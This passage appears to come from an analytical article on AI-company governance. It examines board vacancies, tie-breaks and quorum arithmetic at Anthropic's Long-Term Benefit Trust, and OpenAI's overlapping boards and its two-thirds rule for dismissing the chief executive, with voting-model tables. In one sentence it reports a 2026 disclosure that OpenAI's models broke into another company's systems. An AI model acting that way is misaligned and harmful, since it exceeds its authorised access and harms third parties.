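| July 9, 2026 | Anthropic announces Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee | 4 trustees |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the trust | 3 trustees |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins the trust | 4 trustees |

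The trust had been expected to elect its first director in September 2023, so Kreps arrived about eight months late.

The table counts Liddell as a Class T director, but this is an inference. Anthropic said the trust appointed Narasimhan, but its notice about Liddell did not say who chose him. Loops assigns him to the trust by elimination, since the stockholders' three seats were already filled. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first read the record the same way. He then decided that Anthropic had more likely been counting Daniela Amodei as the trust's appointee when it announced in April that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. The charter makes loops's reading more likely. On either reading, the trust had four of seven directors after Narasimhan joined and three of six after Kreps left.

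The majority therefore lasted 38 days. Anthropic had reached it well before its deadline, which Kingston puts at September 2027, and lost it when one person resigned. Loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

Cuéllar left the trust because he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, an appointment Constantin (2026) reported on August 4 in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Trustees must be independent of the company's management, so he could not do both jobs. Kahn (2026) confirms in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the seat still open after Stubbs joined was Cuéllar's. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained. The fourth trustee was Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

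### Three votes against three

After Kreps left, the board had three Class T directors and three directors elected by stockholders. Either group could normally have blocked the other by forcing a tie, but according to loops, Anthropic's charter lets the chief executive break a tie if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote.

The tie-break matters more than the vacancy. An empty seat alone would have deprived the trust's Class T directors of their majority but left them able to block any proposal. Because of the tie-break, Dario Amodei and two colleagues could pass a motion that all three Class T directors opposed.

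The outcome of a split vote also depends on who attends. The next table assumes that Anthropic uses Delaware's default quorum, which is four here, and that the tie-break does not count toward it.

| Directors attending | Result if each group votes together |
|---|---|
| All six | 3–3, and Dario Amodei breaks the tie |
| Two Class T directors and all three others | The others win 3–2 |
| All three Class T directors and two others | The Class T directors win 3–2 |
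| Two from each group | 2–2; Dario Amodei breaks the tie if he is present, and otherwise the motion fails |
| Three from one group and none from the other | No quorum |

The three Class T directors could still stop a decision by staying away, because the other three cannot form a quorum by themselves unless Anthropic's bylaws set it at three, the lowest Delaware allows for a seven-seat board. Staying away would be a drastic step, since the board could do no ordinary business in the meantime.

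Directors do not have to vote with whoever elected them, and the board may never have split three to three along these lines. The calculation shows who would win a serious disagreement about safety or money, which is the situation the trust exists for.

#### Dismissing the chief executive

A vote on Dario Amodei's own job would presumably count as a conflict of interest, so the tie-break would not apply, but the vacancy would still help him.

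If Anthropic's board were full, its four Class T directors could meet and dismiss the chief executive without the other directors, even if one of the four disagreed. OpenAI's four directors had comparable power in November 2023.

With only three Class T directors, the result depends on what the others do:

- If all six attend and he stays in the room, three votes are only half of those present. The motion fails even if he abstains.
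- If he withdraws and the other two stay, five directors are present and three votes are a majority. The motion passes.
- If Daniela Amodei, his sister, withdraws as well, four are present. The board still has a quorum, and the motion passes three to one or with one abstention.
- If Razavi is also absent, only the three Class T directors are left and the meeting has no quorum.

On a six-person board, the trust's directors need at least one of the other three directors to attend, and they need the chief executive to leave. A seventh director would remove both conditions.

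### A majority of the authorized members

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, says the Class T directors will together make up "a majority of the authorized members of our board of directors". Four Class T seats out of seven would meet that description even if all four were vacant.

| Class T directors in office | All directors in office | Result of a split vote if everyone attends |
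|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Class T directors win 4–3 |
| 3 | 6 | Tie, which the chief executive breaks |
| 2 | 5 | The others win 3–2 |
| 1 | 4 | The others win 3–1 |
| 0 | 3 | No quorum |

The S-1's statement is true in every row, but the trust's appointees outnumber the other directors only in the first. If one of the other directors' three seats had emptied instead of Kreps's, the Class T directors would have outnumbered the rest four to two.

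At the default quorum of four, the three other directors cannot hold a meeting without at least one Class T director. If the trust left all its seats empty, the board would be unable to act. If the bylaws set the quorum at three, however, the other three directors could meet and control the board on their own.

Enlarging the board could again leave the trust's directors without a majority of the sitting board, even if no one resigns. Suppose Anthropic moves from seven seats to nine and gives the trust five of them, so it keeps a majority of the authorized seats. The stockholders fill their new seat at once, but the trust takes six months to find a candidate. Until then, the board has four Class T directors and four others, and the chief executive's tie-break again decides evenly split votes.

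#### When the power to appoint is enough

The trust can end its disadvantage at any time by electing someone. It holds the only Class T share, and Delaware lets stockholders act by signed consent unless the charter forbids it, so the trust could fill the seat in a day with one document. Any two of the three remaining Class T directors could also have filled it, unless the charter reserves the choice to the trust.

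This works well when the trustees know about a decision in advance. The Class T stock entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. If the notice arrives early enough and the trustees have a willing candidate, they can restore their majority before the board votes.

Empty board seats are most dangerous when the board can make an irreversible decision before the trust fills them. A board can replace an executive or approve a contract within days, and it may not have to notify the trust. A new Class T majority could later reverse some of these decisions, for example by rehiring an executive or repealing a policy. But it could not recall a model whose weights the company had given away, and it would struggle to cancel shares that investors had already bought.

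The trust may also be less free to choose directors than its share suggests. Loops noticed that the charter mentions a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and thought the agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The S-1 says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors.

### If the trust cannot act, or does not

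A board seat stays empty if the trustees cannot reach a valid decision. The number of trustees therefore matters for the same reason as the number of directors, but corporate law's quorum defaults apply only to boards, so the trust agreement sets the trustees' quorum rules.

In August 2026 the trust had only three trustees for its five seats, so its quorum and voting rules mattered in practice. If a majority of the five seats must attend and a majority of those attending must agree, three trustees could act and two of them could choose a director, but the trust could do nothing if one more trustee left. If the agreement instead counts only trustees in office, two trustees could still act and, given enough vacancies on the board, choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. If any decision needs three votes, the three trustees must be unanimous.

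Drawing on the S-1, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust had five seats, one of them empty. Investors had not used a supermajority to shrink the trust, a possibility Kingston had raised after counting three trustees.

A shortage of trustees does not obviously explain the vacancy on the board. The trust had at least three members from July onward, and three were enough to add Stubbs as a trustee, though electing a director might need more votes.

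Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust gives no minimum number of trustees and no deadline for electing a director, and it doesn't name anyone who would choose trustees if all five left. These gaps mattered more while the governing documents were private. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, criticized the trust on October 22 for operating under undisclosed provisions. Anthropic published the provisions four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement, the founder agreements and five charter and bylaw documents among the S-1's 33 exhibits.

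Outsiders can do little if the trust leaves a seat empty. A stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery to order an overdue annual meeting, but only the trust could vote for Class T directors at that meeting. Loops found nothing in the charter that would let other stockholders override the trust.

The stockholders' remedy is to change the trust itself. Anthropic's 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities were to rise as the trust gained seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

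That remedy for a vacancy is awkward because, if the trustees stopped appointing directors, the people best placed to step in would be the founders and staff whom those directors are supposed to oversee. They might repair the trust but would have little reason to strengthen it.

### After the public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $93.5 billion before expenses, plus $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies.

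The offering changed who elects the three directors outside the trust's control. Anthropic created a single Class F share for a company that its seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of those three directors. Public stockholders share the other 49.9%, so they cannot elect a director whom the founders' company opposes.

The founders can use that power only if most of them agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the holders of the publicly traded Class A stock. If the company that owns the share goes 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in it, the share disappears, and the public stockholders would then presumably elect the three directors.

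With all seven founders still involved, four of them could therefore choose three directors. If a Class T seat were vacant, the trust would also have only three directors on the board. Before the offering, one of the founders' three directors had instead answered to outside investors, who might have sided with the trust's directors on some questions and with management on others. Afterward, the founders could choose all three, and one founder was also the chief executive.

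The charter that took effect with the offering determines whether Dario Amodei can still break a tie. Loops described the September version and predicted that Anthropic would amend it again just before the offering, which it had to do to create the founders' share. If the new charter dropped the tie-break, a tie caused by a vacancy would again leave the board deadlocked instead of giving Amodei's side the win.

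The Nasdaq listing puts little pressure on the trust to fill an empty seat. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. It still needs a full audit committee, and Nasdaq's cure period would apply if a departure left that committee with too few members.

Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops. The notices on Anthropic's *Announcements* page from October 26 to November 10 name no new director, and neither does the company's statement on the closing of the offering. The seat may still have been filled, because a company can disclose a new director in a securities filing without a press notice. But Anthropic had not announced a successor when the public began buying shares, six months after Kreps left.

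### Was the trust too slow?

Critics had doubted the trust's strength long before Kreps resigned. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, argues that even a well-intentioned agreement could easily leave the trust weak in practice, because the trust is meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives. The late first appointment was consistent with that doubt. In October 2026 loops thought the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat", and Kingston had seen no timeline for doing so.

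The trust has a reasonable defense. Anthropic's published plan set out when the trust would gain the right to elect directors, but gave no deadline for using it. Finding suitable people also takes time, and Anthropic's board had spent a year searching for the first trustees. A director of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars needs to understand the business and have no ties to competitors, suppliers or large customers, which by 2026 must have ruled out much of the technology industry.

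The record from 2026 partly supports both sides. Two directors joined about two months apart, in February and April, so the trust could act quickly once it had candidates, though the searches for them may have started long before. Between May and October it also recruited Bernanke and Stubbs as trustees, filling the seats on the trust before the one on the board.

Judging by seat counts alone, it is hard to justify appointing a fourth trustee before a fourth Class T director. The trustee made the trust more resilient, but the director would have restored the trust's majority on the board. Perhaps the trustees wanted more colleagues before making such an important choice, or perhaps their preferred candidate was not yet available.

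The trust could also have avoided a rushed permanent appointment by electing an experienced person for a few months while it continued the search, since it can remove Class T directors as well as elect them. A temporary director would have had the same vote as any other director. Such a person might have been hard to find shortly before a public offering, when directors take on legal responsibility for what the company tells investors, and the trust might have had to remove a temporary director who wanted to stay.

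The defense is more convincing for 2023 than for 2026. In 2023 the trust was entitled to only one of five seats, so an eight-month delay left it without a director but could not have deprived it of a majority. In 2026 the empty seat was the trust's fourth of seven, which would have given it a majority. While that seat was empty, the chief executive's side could win a vote that it would have lost with a full board.

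## OpenAI's boards since 2023: more directors and a two-thirds rule

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had three directors: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. By September 2026 it had eleven, and nine of them also sat on a separate board for the business. Under a bylaw from October 2025, the company reportedly cannot dismiss its chief executive unless two thirds of its nonemployee directors agree.

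### From three directors to eleven

When OpenAI announced the three-person board, Taylor, its chair, promised to expand it. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. D'Angelo, who had signed the dismissal, was not on the committee.

The review ended in March 2024, and OpenAI announced four more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart; and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investment fund executive, followed in January 2025, as *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board* reports.

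Summers resigned in November 2025. The date of Simo's departure is unclear, but by June 2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors, without Summers or Simo. In July the company added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) took the choice of two bankers as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests.

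| Date | Change | Nonprofit's directors | Company's directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the board | 3 | – |
| March 2024 | Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join | 7 | – |
| Later in 2024 | Nakasone and Kolter join | 9 | – |
| January 2025 | Ogunlesi joins | 10 | – |
| By June 2026 | Summers and Simo have left | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026 | Vélez and Vince join both boards | 10 | 9 |
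| September 2026 | Christiano joins the nonprofit's board | 11 | 9 |

The table counts people, so it cannot show how many seats were vacant. If the nonprofit kept ten authorized seats throughout, Summers's seat was empty for about eight months. If it cut the number to eight after the two departures, it had no vacancies, and the July appointments filled new seats. This made little practical difference, because eight directors exceed the default quorum of six on a ten-seat board.

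### Two boards with nine directors in common

In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, each with its own board. OpenAI put nearly all the same people on both boards to avoid what it called "fragmented governance". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, reported that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors were not also on the company's board.

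Those two are Kolter and Christiano, who attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The other nine are Altman and eight people who do not work for OpenAI. Nobody appears to sit only on the company's board.

If one of the nine shared directors resigns from both boards, the Foundation has ten directors and the company eight. The default quorums stay at six for the Foundation and five for the company, because vacant seats still count toward the total. Five such resignations would leave the company with four directors, too few for a quorum. The Foundation would have six, just enough for a quorum, and could appoint replacements to the company's board. After a sixth resignation, neither board could do ordinary business.

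Only the Foundation can appoint company directors, which also appears to displace the usual Delaware rule that lets remaining directors fill a vacancy. But the company's directors hold nine of the Foundation's eleven votes, so in practice they still choose the successor through the Foundation.

A director can also leave one board and stay on the other. If the Foundation removed a director from the company's board, that person could still vote on the Foundation's board unless it removed them from that board too.

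Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, argues that this overlap could make the Foundation's control meaningless. If the directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, they have little reason to use the Foundation's powers against it. Directors who serve only the Foundation would not have a majority unless four more of the eleven gave up their company seats.

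Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the Foundation's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. His testimony is evidence against Weissman's claim, but it shows a committee using a specific power over safety, which is little evidence of whether the whole Foundation board would replace the company's directors.

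### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General gave the Foundation a year, until late October 2026, to slightly reduce the overlap between its board and the company's. By then, at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair of the safety committee, had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware likewise expected that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors would hold no seat on the company's board.

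In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had not named the second director after ten months, although it had found two new people for both boards. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition. Whether it satisfies California's depends on the meaning of "current". If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and an existing director should have given up a company seat. OpenAI's description of the plan fits that reading, since it said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies.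 A newcomer also serves the clause's apparent purpose at least as well as someone who had spent a year on the company's board.

Moving an existing director would have shrunk the company's board from nine members to eight, whereas Christiano's appointment left it at nine.

California's agreement sets no minimum size for either board and no deadline for filling a vacancy. If Christiano resigned next year, the Foundation would again have only one director without a company seat, and the agreement provides no grace period to correct this. The attorney general could take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The agreement does not invalidate the boards' decisions in the meantime.

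A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, which means at least five on a board of nine. Employees and managers cannot count as independent, and the company's board decides whether anyone else has a relationship that could compromise their judgment. In June 2026, OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince, who joined the next month, both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

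The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The Delaware Department of Justice must also receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. These conditions make it harder to weaken the Foundation's power over the company's board, but they do not require the Foundation to use that power.

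### The two-thirds rule

The rule on dismissing the chief executive became public on May 10, 2026, in court documents from *Musk v. Altman*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, had analyzed it for Musk's side. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer testified about the customary practices of nonprofits, including those with a for-profit subsidiary. Musk, who lost the case later in May, had asked for Altman's removal as chief executive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

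According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a summary on an e-commerce news site, dismissing the chief executive now takes the votes of two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. Before October 2025, the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which needed only a simple majority. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano have no vote on the chief executive's job.

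Dismissal takes the votes of two-thirds of the nonemployee directors, rounded up. Blocking it takes one-third of them, rounded down, plus one. With eight such directors, the number in September 2026, dismissal takes six votes, so three directors can block it. A ninth would leave the requirement at six but raise the number needed to block to four.

Shopifreaks also reports Schizer's conclusion that Altman could keep the job with the support of only two other directors, which does not fit the rule as the same article describes it. The company's board then had seven voting members, six of them nonemployees. Dismissal required the votes of two thirds of the nonemployees, or four directors, so Altman needed three allies to block it. Two would have been enough only if the rule counted all seven directors, including Altman, because dismissal would then have taken five votes.

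The table compares the two versions with a simple majority. It shows how many other directors had to side with Altman to defeat a motion to dismiss him, assuming that every director attended and Altman voted where allowed.

| Rule | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the Foundation's board | 3 of 7 | 5 of 10 |
| Majority of the company's board | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors | 3 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
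| Two thirds of all the company's directors | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

As Shopifreaks describes the rule, dismissing Altman in May required four votes if everyone attended. Four was also a majority of the seven-member company board, so the two-thirds requirement gave him no extra protection. After Vélez and Vince joined, dismissal required six votes, while blocking it still required three.

#### Absent directors and empty seats

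The summary does not specify whether the rule means two thirds of the directors at a meeting, the directors in office or all authorized seats. These readings can produce very different results.

If the two-thirds rule counts only the directors present, three votes could dismiss the chief executive at a poorly attended meeting. The default quorum on the company's board is five, so Altman and four others could meet, and three of those four would be enough to reach two thirds. Altman's supporters would have to attend to prevent this.

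If the two-thirds rule applies to everyone in office, an absence has the same effect as a vote against dismissal, and each vacancy lowers the number from which the two thirds is calculated. The next table compares this reading with one that also counts empty seats, assuming the company has nine seats for nonemployee directors.

| Nonemployee directors in office | Votes to dismiss, counting people in office | Votes to block | Votes to dismiss, counting all nine seats | Votes to block |
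|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 (impossible) | – |

If empty seats count when calculating the two-thirds threshold, each resignation makes the chief executive harder to dismiss. With three vacancies, a single director can block a dismissal, and with four, dismissal is impossible. A chief executive opposed by a majority of the directors would therefore benefit from any delay in filling the seats.

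If vacant seats do not count toward the total, the effect of a departure depends on the board's size. Going from nine directors to eight helps the chief executive, since dismissal still takes six votes but three directors can now block it instead of four. Going from eight to seven lowers the requirement to five votes, which makes dismissal easier only if the departing director would have opposed it.

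### Whether the Foundation could get round the rule

The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, so a majority of its board may be able to dismiss the chief executive by first replacing directors who oppose the dismissal. Suppose five of the eight nonemployee directors want Altman to go. They would be one vote short of the required two-thirds on the company's board. On the Foundation's board, they would need only Kolter or Christiano to join them to have six of the eleven votes, a majority even if everyone attends.

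They could use those votes to remove one of Altman's three supporters from the company's board. Seven nonemployee directors would remain, and five votes would be enough to dismiss Altman. If vacant seats count, the Foundation would also have to fill the empty seat with someone who supported the dismissal, which would give them six of eight votes.

Four nonemployee directors could do the same if Kolter and Christiano both joined them. The six would have to replace two of the other four nonemployee directors with people who agreed with them. Three nonemployee directors would not be enough, because with Kolter and Christiano they would have only five of the Foundation's eleven votes. The two-step method therefore reduces the number of existing nonemployee directors who must turn against Altman from six to four.

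The new directors would have to come from outside. Kolter cannot take a company seat while chairing the safety committee, and if Christiano took one, the Foundation would lose its second separate director. Finding suitable people could take weeks. California's 21-day notice rule does not mention replacing directors, but Delaware might regard suddenly replacing several of them as a significant change in governance.

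This argument assumes that the Foundation can remove company directors by simple majority and that Altman's supporters could not otherwise stop it. A supermajority rule in the Foundation's own bylaws would prevent a simple majority from removing them. The company's board may also have a more direct option. If it can amend its bylaws by simple majority, five of its nine directors could repeal the two-thirds rule and then dismiss the chief executive by an ordinary majority vote. Drafters who want a supermajority rule to last usually protect it from repeal by simple majority.

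The Foundation also shares the power to remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's stockholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board (three directors on a board of nine) in any twelve months.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If votes followed those stakes, employees and other investors could have reached two thirds without the Foundation only if Microsoft voted with them.

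Suppose six of the eight nonemployee directors favored dismissal, and stockholders removed three of them before the vote. Five nonemployee directors would remain, and dismissal would need four votes but have only three. Only the Foundation could fill the empty seats, so the outcome would depend on whether it did so before the company's board met.

### The case for a higher threshold, and the case against it

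The main argument for requiring broad agreement comes from the events of 2023. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The directors had not expected their decision to destabilize the company. When a decision needs six votes out of eight, its supporters have to persuade more directors, some of whom may ask the questions that the 2023 board skipped.

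A two-thirds rule would not have stopped Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, because four of the six directors signed it. Counting only nonemployee directors would have made the threshold easier to meet, because all three (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) were in favor. A rule that gave the chief executive notice of the complaints and a chance to answer them would address WilmerHale's criticisms more directly, but the board would lose the element of surprise, which Sutskever had thought essential.

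The risk of company-wide disruption is another reason for caution in dismissing a chief executive. A dismissal that passes by one vote may not survive if employees and investors resist it, as they did in 2023. Six of eight directors would be harder to force out than a bare majority. But the same threshold would apply if the chief executive had misled the board or ignored a serious danger, and waiting for a sixth vote could then do more harm than acting without it.

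The safety committee reduces that danger somewhat, because it can halt a model's release without dismissing anyone. But it cannot make an uncooperative chief executive tell it what it needs to know. The July 2026 disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems makes this a practical concern. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier security failures that led to the break-in.

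Shopifreaks cites figures from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, showing that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024. It adds that most governance organizations regard such rules as a way for insiders to entrench themselves. These rules are only loosely comparable to a special threshold for a board to dismiss its chief executive, because at listed companies they usually apply to stockholders' votes on matters such as mergers and charter amendments.

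The better objection is that a chief executive can influence who sits on the board. Months before the new bylaw, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) called a repeat of 2023 possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because Altman by then had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. If that is right, the threshold adds little in ordinary times but would matter after a serious failure, when some loyal directors had changed their minds and three had not.

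Nonemployee directors can also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor runs a company that is an OpenAI partner and that D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a supplier with a $20 billion contract. Those ties do not show how any of the four would vote, but four votes are more than enough to block a dismissal. If all four recused themselves and the rule still counted every nonemployee director in office, the other four could not reach the six votes needed to dismiss.

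## What research says about the best size for a board

A larger board makes it harder for two or three people to act for a whole organization, but it does not necessarily make better decisions. Most studies of nonprofits either link larger boards with more money or find no effect, while most studies of companies link larger boards with lower profits. Few boards in either set of studies were as small as OpenAI's in 2023 or Anthropic's in 2026.

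### What another director adds

In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) present the theoretical arguments for and against larger boards, then test the theory on German companies. A larger board has more total time to monitor and advise managers, and its directors bring more information and a wider range of backgrounds. But it is also harder to coordinate, and its members are tempted to free-ride by leaving the work to colleagues. An organization that needs many directors may also have to accept weaker ones.

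A board also needs enough directors to fill its committees. Three committees of three members each require nine directors if nobody serves on more than one. On a board of five, four directors would have to sit on two committees.

A larger board leaves each director less time to speak. If everyone speaks for an equal share of a two-hour meeting, each director gets 40 minutes on a board of three, about 13 minutes on a board of nine and less than 8 on a board of sixteen. The number of pairs of directors who might misunderstand each other, or need to settle a disagreement before the meeting, grows from 3 to 36 to 120.

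### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the benefit of numbers an exact form in 1785. Suppose a vote has one right answer, each of n directors finds it with probability p, and no director's judgment depends on anyone else's. The probability that a majority is right is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directors out of n. If three directors are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability C(3, 2) × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%, where C(3, 2) is 3. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for each director alone.

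| Directors voting | Majority is right | Tie | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | – | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | – | 31.7% |
| 6 | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| 7 | 71.0% | – | 29.0% |
| 8 | 59.4% | 23.2% | 17.4% |
| 9 | 73.3% | – | 26.7% |

Each additional pair of directors helps less than the last. Going from three to five adds 3.5 percentage points, from five to seven adds 2.8, and from seven to nine adds 2.3.

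If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, as on an ill-informed board, a larger group is less accurate. For example, nine directors who are each right only 40% of the time reach the right answer in 26.7% of votes.

In the same model, directors on larger boards have more reason to free-ride because each vote is less likely to decide the matter. On a board of three, one director's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens 48% of the time. On a board of nine, it is decisive only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 23% of the time, so a director's preparation is about half as likely to change the result.

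A small drop in effort is enough to cancel the gain from having more directors. If the nine directors prepare less carefully and are each right 56% of the time instead of 60%, as a group they are right slightly less often than three directors who are each right 60% of the time.

#### Ties and empty seats

A board of six reaches a majority for the right answer less often than a board of three, because more than a quarter of its votes end in a tie. Since a tie defeats a motion, six directors pass a motion that deserves to pass 54.4% of the time and reject one that deserves to fail 82.1% of the time. Seven directors decide correctly 71.0% of the time in both cases.

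Losing the seventh director therefore makes the board less likely to change anything. At an AI developer this could help or harm safety, depending on the motion's wording. A tie defeats a motion to release a model, but it also defeats a motion to delay the release, which then goes ahead.

A tie-breaking vote removes this bias but restores only part of the accuracy. When six directors split evenly, three of them are right. If the chief executive is one of the six and breaks the tie, as Anthropic's charter allowed in September 2026, the tie-break is therefore right only half the time on average. The board is then right 68.3% of the time overall, the same as a board of five.

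By this measure, leaving the seventh seat empty lowers the accuracy of each Anthropic board vote by less than three percentage points. But in the model, all directors are equally good judges and have the same goal. The vacancy matters far more if the trust's directors and the others want different things, because it then changes which group wins.

#### Requiring more than a majority

The formula can also show the effect of a supermajority rule. Under OpenAI's two-thirds rule, dismissing the chief executive reportedly takes the votes of six of eight nonemployee directors. Suppose each director judges the case independently and is right 60% of the time.

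| Votes needed out of eight | Board dismisses a chief executive who should go | Board dismisses one who should stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.4% | 17.4% |
| 6 | 31.5% | 5.0% |

The higher threshold prevents about seven in ten wrongful dismissals, but it also prevents nearly half of the justified ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on which mistake would do more damage and how often each kind of case arises.

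### Why real directors are not independent

Directors read the same board papers, which the chief executive's staff usually write, so one misleading report can deceive all of them. They also talk to one another before voting. Of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, three had read a long memo by the fourth. If the memo had been wrong, having more directors read it would not have corrected the error.

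Suppose the directors follow the same report in half of all votes, and the report is right 60% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently. A board of nine is right 66.7% of the time and a board of three 62.4%, so the larger board's advantage shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to 4.3. If the directors followed the report every time, a board of any size would be right 60% of the time.

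Voting blocs reduce a board's accuracy even more. Suppose two directors on a seven-person board always vote with the chief executive, while the other four vote independently. The bloc needs only one more vote to win, so the board nearly always decides correctly when the chief executive is right, but all four independent directors must be right to outvote the bloc when the chief executive is wrong. Overall, this board is right 63.6% of the time, slightly less often than a board of three independent directors.

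The formula leaves out a benefit of dependence between directors' votes. Discussion makes the votes more alike, but it can also make each director better informed, and a group that shares its evidence may do better than one that votes without discussion. Directors who notice something the others missed are useful mainly because they can persuade the others.

Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a chief executive misled the board. How much risk to accept for the sake of a mission is partly a question of values, so directors who agree on every fact could still disagree about it. A larger board can represent more points of view on such questions, but nobody can measure its accuracy.

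### How large nonprofit boards are

The typical American nonprofit board is larger than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has had. In a survey that BoardSource (2010) cited, the average board had 16 members and the median had 15. BoardSource warned that these averages describe existing boards and are not a recommendation. It also said that new boards often start small and grow as programs diversify, and that large boards are common at older institutions whose directors mainly raise money.

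McCambridge (2017) reported in *The Goldilocks Approach to Nonprofit Board Size* that average board size had fallen steadily for 20 years by the time of BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* (2017), a survey of more than 1,300 nonprofits. It was unclear whether changing beliefs about good governance had caused the decline. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Nonprofit Boards Need to Do to Protect the Public Interest*, most boards have between eight and fourteen members.

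BoardSource asked about board size again in the summer of 2026. Its *Overview of LWI Participants* reports that 468 public charities took part. Of those, 40% had an annual income below $1 million and only 16% had more than $10 million, so few of them resembled an AI developer. The charities volunteered, and BoardSource surveyed each one only once. Its *Survey collection* acknowledges that the results may not apply to all charities and cannot show that one thing caused another.

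### What studies of nonprofits have found

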